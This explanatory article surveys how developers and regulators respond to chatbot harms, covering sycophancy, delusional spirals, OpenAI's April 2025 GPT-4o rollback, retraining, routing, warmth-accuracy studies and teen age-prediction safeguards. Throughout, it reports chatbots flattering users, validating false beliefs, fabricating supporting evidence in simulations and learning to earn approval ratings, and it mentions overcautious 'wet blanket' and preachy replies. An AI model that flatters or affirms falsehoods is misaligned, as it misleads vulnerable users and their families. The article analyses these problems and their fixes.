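# How AI developers and governments respond to documented harms from chatbots

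## What counts as a documented harm, and the kinds of response

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most now run on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of what a user types. ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Claude (Anthropic) and Grok (xAI) are general assistants, which people use for anything from spreadsheets to marital advice. A companion chatbot is one built or used for a continuing personal relationship. One example is Character.AI, an app in which the software plays characters. The two categories overlap because some people treat a general assistant as a friend, partner or parent, and legal definitions differ on whether that makes the assistant a companion.

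Since 2024, users, families and doctors have reported serious harms, including delusions, dependence, psychiatric admissions and deaths by suicide, after long use of both sorts of product. A developer that learns of such a harm can change the model, restrict the product, warn users or report what happened. Governments and courts can require any of these. The appropriate response depends on what went wrong, which is still disputed for most reported harms.

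Much of the dispute concerns sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It can arise unintentionally during post-training, the stage after a model has learned from text, when its developer shapes how it behaves towards users. The model generates answers, a reward signal scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score often depends on human approval, such as users' thumbs-up ratings. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, note that users often rate agreeable answers well and engage more with agreeable bots. An answer that calls a business plan brilliant may therefore outscore one that points out its flaw. Over many answers, the model learns to agree even when the user is wrong.

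A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user grows more and more confident in a false belief that the chatbot keeps validating. Journalists often call the result "AI psychosis", while some psychiatrists prefer "AI-associated delusions". Michigan Public (2026) found that people also use "spiral" for unhealthy emotional attachments and mental health crises, so two counts of "spirals" may include different kinds of cases.

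### How a harm becomes documented

A harm is documented once other people can examine a record of it. The record may be a complaint, a news story, a court filing, a medical report, a study or a company's own data. Nearly all of these provide better evidence of how the chatbot behaved than of whether the person would have stayed well without it.

User complaints are the most plentiful. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from r/ChatGPT, a large discussion forum on Reddit, covering July to December 2025. They searched with 73 keywords related to sycophancy, read closely through part of the material and sorted what users reported into five concerns:

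- Inducing delusion: ChatGPT validates or escalates a false belief.
- Digressing narratives: it recasts a situation in a way the user did not intend. One user wanted help with a dismissal email and got a text that made the colleague a villain.
- Implicating users for the model's limitations: it meets a correction by suggesting that the user misunderstood. Noshin and Sultana consider this the least studied of the five.
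- Inducing addiction: users come to depend on it for reassurance or everyday decisions.
- Providing unsupervised psychological support: people manage trauma or distress through it with no clinician involved, and a model update can remove the support overnight.

By a rough keyword count, about 2.56% of the discussion concerned delusion and 1.4% addiction. The researchers had already selected these conversations for their link to sycophancy, so the percentages don't show how many ChatGPT users have either problem. Reddit's users are also younger, more Western and more technically minded than the public. Many of the most serious accounts are second-hand descriptions of a friend, cousin or partner, who was sometimes already ill.

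Reporters can go further by reading chat logs and interviewing relatives and doctors. *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by The Observer republished by the Pulitzer Center, follows Jim, a 51-year-old English sign-maker who talked to Grok for hours at a time in early 2025 and stopped sleeping. That April, the authorities detained him under the Mental Health Act. His doctors now believe his chatbot use caused a psychotic episode. Jim had never experienced psychosis before, but he had diagnoses of ADHD and post-traumatic stress disorder and a past heroin addiction, and reporting on his case alone cannot show how much each factor contributed.

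A clinical case report can rule out some other explanations. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. Over eight weeks of heavy ChatGPT use, he became convinced that he had found a way to predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs, and the chatbot consistently reinforced the belief. Doctors found no physical disorder or history of drug use. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job. Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. A single case can hardly support a stronger conclusion, because first manic episodes often come in early adulthood anyway, and mania itself can make a person type to a chatbot all night. In an article excerpted by the AI Incident Database,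 a public collection of reported AI failures, the psychiatrist Joe Pierre says the open question is why a person would "just happen to coincidentally" become psychotic while using a chatbot.

Lawsuits can make long chat transcripts public, but a complaint is one side's account. OpenAI has objected that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, quoted selectively from his chats in their suit. A settlement doesn't establish whether a chatbot caused the harm. In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, published on an app maker's website, Moen (2026) reviewed US dockets and attorneys general's filings and found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Every causal claim in those cases therefore remains an allegation.

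Stanford University researchers studied transcripts of 19 human–chatbot interactions with help from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who have been through spirals. According to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, they found that the chatbots encouraged users' sense of grandeur and used affectionate, intimate language. The transcripts are good evidence of what the chatbots wrote, but they come from conversations that went wrong. Without comparable conversations that did not go wrong, researchers can't tell which features caused the harm.

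Chandra and colleagues ran a simulation with no human users. Their simulated user starts by giving a yes-or-no claim a 50% chance of being true, then revises that figure by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In each round, the user voices an opinion and the bot replies with one piece of evidence. An impartial reply gives a true data point picked at random, while a sycophantic reply gives whatever evidence, true or invented, will most strengthen the opinion the user just voiced. The user assumes every reply is impartial and updates accordingly.

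Almost no simulated users reached 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds when the bot was fully impartial. The share was significantly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached half when every reply was. A bot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled people, but less often at every setting. Because the researchers varied only the sycophancy, the results are clear evidence that sycophancy can produce spirals in a model of a reasoner, but they don't show how often this happens to people.

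Only developers have data that covers all of their users. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 0.07%, showed possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. The figure counts signs in conversations regardless of their cause, and some of those users would have been ill without ChatGPT. According to the Pulitzer Center article, OpenAI has not disclosed how it defines or detects these signs, and even its own advisory council on well-being does not know how it arrived at the figure. The company has said that the estimate may change significantly. The Hustle applies the percentage to a billion users and gets close to 700,000 people, which assumes that the rate has stayed the same even though the models and the user base have changed.

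### How many cases there are

Case counts usually come from the Human Line Project. Etienne Brisson, a young Canadian entrepreneur, founded it in March 2025 while his uncle was in a psychiatric hospital after a chatbot-related breakdown, and began by collecting stories on Reddit. Futurism reported early on that the group's online form had received just over 50 submissions. In February 2026, Chandra and colleagues gave a figure of almost 300 cases, based on press coverage from 2025. The latest published figure is 376, from The Observer's investigation of 16 April 2026, and the tally has probably grown since.

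The 376 cases are self-reported and may not have been confirmed by a clinician. Chandra and colleagues describe them as people who became highly confident in outlandish beliefs, while The Observer describes them as psychiatric emergencies, a narrower and more serious category. The group also has a stake in the dispute, since it works with lawyers who sue chatbot companies and its first employee, Allan Brooks, is suing OpenAI. The reports may still be true, but the figure measures how many people found the group and blamed a chatbot. It leaves out people who never heard of the group and may include people whose illness had another cause.

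Several other figures are easy to confuse with this one. The group's membership, about 200 in January 2026 and later about 400, includes friends and relatives. The Observer separately identified at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases that allege wrongful death or serious psychiatric harm. The lawyer Meetali Jain estimates that around 250 people have contacted her organisation since May 2024 about harms they attribute to chatbots (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026). Jain works with the Human Line Project, so the same person may well be counted in more than one of these figures, and adding the figures together would be a mistake.

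### A taxonomy of responses

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of responses to AI incidents. It covers 9,705 entries, each a single news article, from three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted from each article whatever anyone had reportedly done in response. It found no response in 2,803 articles, and a formatting fault lost another nine. The model then gave each of the remaining 6,893 up to five labels from a list of 32.

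The list extends an earlier MIT taxonomy of measures an organisation might plan in advance, grouped under four headings: governance, technical controls, operational processes, and transparency. Popchanovska and colleagues added four categories for things that happen after real incidents and that risk-management frameworks tend to leave out. The table gives the range across the three databases. An incident can fall into several categories.

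| Added category | A reported chatbot example | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective and restrictive actions | OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 | 19.5–25.2% |
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data | 33.5–44.6% |
| Financial, economic and market controls | A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812 after its chatbot misstated the refund policy | 12.6–15.8% |
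| Avoidance and denial | OpenAI said during the Italian dispute that it believed it complied with European data protection law | 3.3–4.4% |

Most labels still fall under the older headings. Across the three databases, operational processes account for 30.4% to 34.6% of labels and transparency measures for 26.1% to 29.7%. The most common label in each database is "incident investigation", followed by "incident reporting". Denial accounts for only 288 of the 23,994 labels. These figures cover all kinds of AI, including self-driving cars and facial recognition, so the mix for chatbots alone could be quite different.

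To check the labelling, two people independently labelled 300 of the entries. Both people applied 66% of the distinct labels that either applied. By the same measure, the model's agreement with each person was 76% and 81%. These results are reasonably consistent, but the people and the model saw only the names of the categories, not their definitions. A separate check found that 86.7% of the extracted statements were faithful to the article. Most of the unfaithful ones had dropped the article's hedging or attribution, which is a troublesome error because so many claims in this field are allegations.

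The survey's larger limit is that it records what the media reported. Popchanovska and colleagues state that a label does not establish that anyone carried out the measure or that it worked, and an announced plan gets the same label as a completed one. Lawsuits make news, but developers usually retrain models out of public view, so the survey probably understates technical fixes and overstates legal action. Silence and delay are rarely reported, so the low figure for denial is hard to trust. Each entry is also based on one article, normally the first in the database's file, so the survey will often miss responses that came months later.

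The databases also have weaknesses. OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis and Mental Health Crisis* (2026), an entry in the AI Incidents Monitor, has an AI-generated summary stating that ChatGPT "directly triggered" several users' psychiatric harms. The OECD says such entries don't represent its official view, but anyone who includes this one in a count of harms is accepting its causal claim.

One of the survey's worked cases, on chatbots and vulnerable users, combines the death of Adam Raine with a study in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as vulnerable adolescents and obtained detailed instructions for harmful behaviour from ChatGPT. Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son dangerous information and at times discouraged him from confiding in his family. Unlike this allegation, the study's result is a finding about the product.

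OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would help users reflect on personal problems instead of answering them directly, and would remind them to take breaks. These changes were labelled a "restrictive action", although a reminder restricts very little. The article presented them as a response to wider criticism, not to the study. OpenAI also said it was working on easier access to emergency services, links to trusted contacts and stronger protections for teenagers, which Popchanovska and colleagues mark as announced only. The parents' lawsuit counts as a legal action from the day they filed it, although no ruling or payment was reported.

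### Voluntary, pressured and compelled responses

The taxonomy classifies a response by what was done and which institution did it, but not by how free the company was to refuse. If a regulator issues an order and the company then rewrites its internal rules, the order is labelled legal and the rewrite is labelled governance. The rewrite would get the same label if the company had acted unprompted. A second classification is needed to show how free the company was, which matters a good deal when judging whether to make a response compulsory.

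A response is compelled when a court, regulator or statute requires it. Italy's action over a privacy harm in 2023 is a clear example. After a data breach exposed users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority immediately limited the processing of Italian users' data and gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done in response. OpenAI shut off access in Italy, fixed several of the violations and resumed the service that spring while the investigation continued. The company still had some choice over how it complied, since the order concerned data and OpenAI withdrew the whole service.

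A pressured response is one that the company could lawfully have refused, but only by risking bad publicity, lawsuits or regulation. For example, OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model within days of public ridicule and alarm over the model's sycophancy, although no authority had ordered it to. Character.AI's settlements with families were also pressured responses, as was its announcement, after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that it had hired a head of trust and safety and more safety engineers.

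Purely voluntary responses, made before any complaint becomes public, must exist, but they are the hardest to find. When a company notices a fault in its own logs and quietly retrains the model, there is no lawsuit or news story, so the case doesn't appear in any of the three databases.

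## Changing the model after a harm is found

Developers rarely explain how they repaired a model, but OpenAI published two accounts within days of withdrawing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short admission that the update was too flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, dated 2 May 2025, describes how the company trains and reviews an update and why its checks missed the fault.

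### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each update, the company tested many small changes to the training separately, combined them into a single model and evaluated the result.

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate ideal responses from people or existing models. Reinforcement learning follows. In this stage OpenAI combines many reward signals, and the weight it gives each one matters as much as the signals themselves. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour) and whether users like it.

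Giving user ratings more weight can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.3 and 0.9. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total and user ratings for 20%, the honest answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.58. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.55.

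The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The explanation fits how reinforcement learning works, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and described no experiment that isolated any one change, so it's unclear how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

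It is also unclear how new that signal was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's post, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) expressed surprise that OpenAI seemed to be training on the ratings for the first time after collecting them for a couple of years. Yet OpenAI's first account describes such ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so perhaps only the way they entered the score had changed.

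The combined model then went through four kinds of check:

- **Offline evaluations** are tests on prepared sets of questions, covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests that decided launches tracked sycophancy.
- **Expert testing** means that experienced staff talk to the model at length. Some testers worried about its changed tone and style, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
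- **Safety evaluations** could block a launch. They mostly concerned harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- **A/B tests** give the new model to a small number of users and compare their ratings, preferences and usage with other users'. These users seemed to like the update.

The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. Flattery would therefore raise the model's score.

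OpenAI therefore had good metrics but a few uneasy testers, and it went ahead with the launch. It later called this "the wrong call". Willison thinks the biggest mistake was giving the metrics more weight than the testers' concerns. That seems right, although the testers had not identified the actual problem either.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the weekend, OpenAI watched early usage and feedback. The new version flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April, it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

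OpenAI then promised to change its launch rules. It would block launches over behavioural problems, including personality, deception and unreliability, even when it could not measure them precisely or A/B tests looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to its review, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It would also announce small updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this one because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI wrote these rules for itself and can change them. It has at least continued to announce small updates. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, a list of its safety publications, includes separate entries for incremental updates such as the October 2026 changes to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

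### Quick repairs and deeper ones

The Sunday-night fix was an edit to the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. An edit requires little work, takes effect quickly and is easy to reverse. Anthropic used the same method in 2026, after its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had got worse in some respects at handling discussions of suicide and self-harm. Anthropic reports that changes to the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, largely dealt with the problem. The company is working to fix it in later models through training.

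A prompt leaves the model's underlying tendencies in place and affects only the products that use it. Other companies that build on the same models through an API, a connection that lets their software send text to the model, generally write their own prompts. A prompt can also cause the fault. One Reddit user claimed that an earlier prompt had told GPT-4o to match a user's "vibe", and blamed the model's sycophancy on that prompt.

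A rollback works only if the developer still has an older version and that version was better. It undoes everything the new training did, including the update's real improvements, and restores whatever was wrong before. OpenAI's staff had been discussing GPT-4o's sycophancy "for a while" before April, so the rollback removed a sharp increase in it but left the older problem in place.

Changing the reward signals deals with the cause more directly. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when flattery pleases people at first but annoys them within a month, but it may do little for someone in a delusional spiral, who can be very satisfied for weeks. The alternative is to penalise the behaviour itself. According to the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI penalises harmful tendencies during training,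 using a language model as the judge, and then audits the finished model for several such tendencies, including sycophancy. This avoids relying on users' approval, but if the judge scores agreeable answers too highly, training would pass that bias on to the model.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and send certain conversations to a different one. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) that it would route some sensitive chats to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Signs of acute distress, for example, would trigger the switch, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI's reason was that its reasoning model applied safety guidelines more consistently.

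Routing depends on detecting the relevant messages, which is hard when they are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. A detector that correctly classified 99% of messages with these signs and 99% of those without them would catch 99 of the 100 but wrongly flag about 10,000 others. False alarms do little harm if the second model is just as good at ordinary conversation, and OpenAI accepts some of them to miss fewer real cases.

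A conversation may spiral without containing a single alarming message. OpenAI has since added "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT take account of signs of risk that emerge over time. In the company's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries, so they don't seem to make ChatGPT much worse for ordinary users. When OpenAI described the summaries, however, they covered only self-harm and harm to others, which would leave out a user who was becoming grandiose but threatened nobody.

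Finally, a developer can retire a model. This is the most thorough option for the developer's own app, but it often has little effect elsewhere. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the models removed from ChatGPT in February 2026 would remain available through the API, so another company could keep offering GPT-4o.

Developers have less control over a model after they publish its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run it. Once people have copied the file, the developer can publish a better model but can't recall the first, edit its prompt or route its conversations. Users can also retrain their copies and undo a repair. Researchers at the University of Oxford made three families of downloadable model noticeably warmer and more sycophantic by retraining them on only 3,667 example exchanges.

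### The October 2025 update

Targeted retraining is slower than any of the quick fixes, and the developer must first decide what a good answer looks like. OpenAI used it to update GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model. It deployed the update on 3 October 2025 and described it later that month in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests and risks.

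OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update covering three areas: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance on the chatbot. For each area, the company mapped the possible harms, began to measure them, had outside experts review its definitions, retrained the model and adjusted the product, then measured again. It wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing what such conversations look like and which replies are desirable or undesirable. It uses these guides to teach the model and to grade it.

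More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed, out of a network of nearly 300 clinicians. Some wrote ideal replies, some rated the safety of different models' replies, and others analysed responses or gave general guidance. The total counts anyone who did at least one of these, so it is a poor measure of how much clinicians influenced the training.

OpenAI also amended the Model Spec. Under the changes, the model should support users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress, respond safely to possible delusion or mania, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. One of the company's published sample replies is to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing and inserting thoughts. The reply acknowledges the fear and plainly denies that any aircraft can do this, without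 arguing about what the user saw in the sky. It also offers calming exercises and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted person.

In another example, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model replies that it wants to add to the good things people give the user, not replace them. It also says it is available at any time, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. Both sample replies end with a question that invites the user to continue. A clinician might well want to keep someone talking in a crisis, but this is harder to defend as a treatment for overuse.

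Clinicians judging whether a reply was desirable agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. Two people answering at random would agree half the time, so a model trained to give desirable replies will satisfy some competent clinicians and disappoint others. OpenAI reports that the update cut replies that fell short of its own standard by 65% to 80%, depending on the area, but the same guides were used to set the standard, train the model and measure the results.

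### What developers changed in 2026

Repairs to one model don't automatically carry over to the next. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday models with versions of GPT-5.6, which it advertised as more focused and more reliable with facts (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). The accompanying system card (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026) includes a test in which a simulated user pursues difficult conversations about self-harm over many turns. The June version of the previous model complied with OpenAI's policies in 96.7% of its replies, while GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 90.1%. The share of replies that broke the rules therefore tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%, although the new model still did better than the version OpenAI was running in May, which complied in 85.2%.

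OpenAI launched it anyway, because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies. The company promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. The decision fits poorly with its commitment after the GPT-4o affair to let proxy measurements block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In OpenAI's defence, its online experiments this time measured bad replies as well as popularity, and the offline test is deliberately harsher than real use. But conversations about self-harm are rare, as OpenAI has often pointed out, so an experiment on live traffic could easily miss a real change.

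The same card has sections on hallucinations, health advice and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), but none on sycophancy. OpenAI may test for it without publishing the results, but the omission is odd given the promises of 2025. Outsiders can't use the card to tell whether sycophancy has become better or worse.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports significant gains on conversations in which no single message reveals a risk of self-harm or violence. It also includes a rule that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. In October, the Hungarian news article *Egy korszak véget ér*, from PCWPlus, reported that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong.

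Anthropic publishes more on sycophancy itself. It treats sycophancy as a question of user wellbeing, alongside conversations about suicide, and evaluates its Claude models on both. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that sycophancy had "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. There is much less evidence on Google. According to the newsletter thezvi, Gemini 3 was less sycophantic than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Spiral-Bench, an outside test in which a language model judges how far a chatbot flatters users and reinforces delusions, but Gemini 3's overall results were middling.

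These reports mostly compare a model with the one before it, and results over a longer period are less encouraging. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news article by Губайловский, covers a Stanford University study of how known weaknesses in language models change over the years. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after a scientific paper first described them, but three became stronger, including sycophancy. A developer's own test results can improve even as sycophancy gets worse, for instance if the tests cover only the forms of flattery it has already trained against.

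### What correction costs

A model trained not to flatter may become unpleasant. Anthropic found that sycophancy fell in Sonnet 5 but that "wet blanket" responses, its term for replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, increased slightly. In January 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to fix unnecessary refusals and preachy answers in ChatGPT. It has since reported that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely and adds fewer judgemental caveats to harmless ones, which suggests that better training can reduce these side effects.

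The harder problem is that the friendliness people like may itself make a model less truthful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this at Oxford on GPT-4o and four downloadable models. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbot's replies with more empathy and validating language, while trying to keep the content the same. The set had 1,617 conversations, according to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to teach each model the warmer style.

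Next, the researchers asked the original and warm models the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, all with answers they could check. They added a personal remark, a false belief or both to some of the questions. A user might mention feeling down and then say they think the Earth is flat. In the study's illustration, the original model corrects the claim, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

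| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of emotion | 8.9 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task, so an extra seven points is a 60% increase in errors on average. The abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points, but 7.4 points is the better estimate for a plain question.

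Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored lower on one. They refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap in error rates to 7.0 points. In the most useful check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors, though the warm and cold texts may have differed in more than warmth.

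This is strong evidence that adding warmth can reduce accuracy, but weaker evidence that making a chatbot colder would fix the problem. Of the three models made colder, one became somewhat more accurate and the other two, including GPT-4o, changed little. A developer who only removes the warmth could lose what people enjoy and gain little accuracy. The models also date from 2024, and the test used short factual questions rather than following people through weeks of conversation.

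Ordinary users are divided over sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed the same Reddit discussions as the study of complaints described earlier. Positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour made up 9.96% of the discussion, and serious concern made up 9.46%. Around 8% was about custom instructions that people had written to make ChatGPT less agreeable.

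These are keyword counts again, so they don't show that a tenth of users want flattery. A list of emotional terms can't reliably distinguish people who enjoy empty praise from people who appreciate a kind reply. The posts also cover the weeks when GPT-4o's admirers were campaigning to get it back.

In the individual accounts, the people who valued affirmation were often dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and a few credited it with saving their lives. One poster who claimed to work in mental health defended GPT-4o for telling struggling people that getting this far was already remarkable. Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers should adapt sycophancy to the context rather than remove it altogether.

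### When users want the old model back

OpenAI learned how strong these attachments were when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025. It reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers protested, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some users said they had never had anyone support them before, which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called a "heartbreaking" reason for the attachment.

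OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o lasted. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that people had asked for more time and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and that it had used their feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could now choose a "Friendly" style and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

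The group was larger than that percentage suggests, since 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported in October 2025 would be about 800,000 people. Most users could not have chosen the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes. TechRadar reported renewed anger. Some people began building their own substitutes, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), in which a psychologist attributes the difficulty of letting go partly to "feel-good hormones". Less than a month later, OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 as well, so anyone who had switched to it had to switch again.

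There is a serious case for giving these users what they want. They are mostly adults, they know they are talking to software, and many have tried the alternatives. A developer that removes a companion because it was too kind is deciding what sort of comfort is good for them, usually without knowing anything about their lives. For someone with no therapist and few friends, the realistic alternative to an overly supportive chatbot may be no support. OpenAI has conceded that one default personality can't suit hundreds of millions of people, and speaks of "treating adults like adults".

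The reply is that users' preferences are a poor guide here to what benefits them. Users' approval helped produce the April 2025 update and then helped it pass the A/B test. In the Oxford experiment, the accuracy gap for warm models was largest on messages that expressed sadness or combined emotion with a false belief, so the people who most want warmth may also be the ones it misleads most. Users cannot easily judge this for themselves, because a conversation that confirms someone's false belief will usually seem like a good one to them. The harm can also reach relatives who never chose the product.

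The reply is convincing about false beliefs but much less so about tone, because someone who wants a chatbot to be gentle, or to remember their dog's name, isn't asking it to lie. The obvious compromise is to let users choose the manner and keep the developer's standard of accuracy fixed, which is roughly what OpenAI's warmth controls are meant to do. But manner and accuracy probably can't be fully separated. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed two of their models to be warm instead of retraining them, the effect was weaker and less consistent, but errors still rose by as much as 12 points in one model and 14 in the other when the user stated a false belief. Newer models may do better. A developer that offers a friendlier setting could check by running its sycophancy tests on every setting, not only the default.

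## Age limits, parental controls and crisis safeguards added by companies

A developer can also add safeguards around a model without changing it, as OpenAI largely did with ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the product is a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, not a separate model. ChatGPT turns these features on for accounts that seem to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media and technology for families.

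Safeguards like these are fairly quick to add, can apply to one group of users and can stay in place when the developer replaces the model. But they depend on the company recognising who is typing and what a message means, and it can get either wrong.

### From a message to a parent's phone

If a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT that she can't see any point in going on, the response depends partly on her age. OpenAI therefore needs some form of age assurance, which can range from asking for a birth date to checking an identity document. The teen settings are already on if she gave her real age when she signed up. If she claimed to be 18, OpenAI has to rely on age prediction, a statistical estimate of whether an account belongs to a minor.

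OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals of a user's age, including how long the account has existed, when the user is active and what age they gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user discusses. An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor can get the adult version back by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an identity-checking company.

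OpenAI promises to apply the teen settings when it is unsure of a user's age, but many teenagers have probably still had the adult version. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million under-18 users a week, so the error could affect up to 12 million of them, though fewer if many had given their real age. The system also mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode who saw proving their age as an invasion of privacy.

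A child may not be protected even if she mentions her age in the chat. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026) ran 1,050 automated experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity between December 2025 and January 2026. They focused mainly on children under 13, whom all five companies bar, though Gemini allows them with a parent's consent. Some test messages gave an age or school year, while others only hinted at the child's age, for example through a young child's spelling.

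When the researchers asked the chatbots to estimate the user's age, they were right 93% to 99% of the time if the user had stated it explicitly. With hints alone, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the conversation went on. None of the chatbots blocked a user they had identified as a child. This is good evidence that an inability to recognise children who state their age did not cause the failure to block them. The companies might still have acted on the accounts later, and OpenAI was only starting to roll out age prediction. But in 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute also found that ChatGPT accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when testers claimed to be 13.

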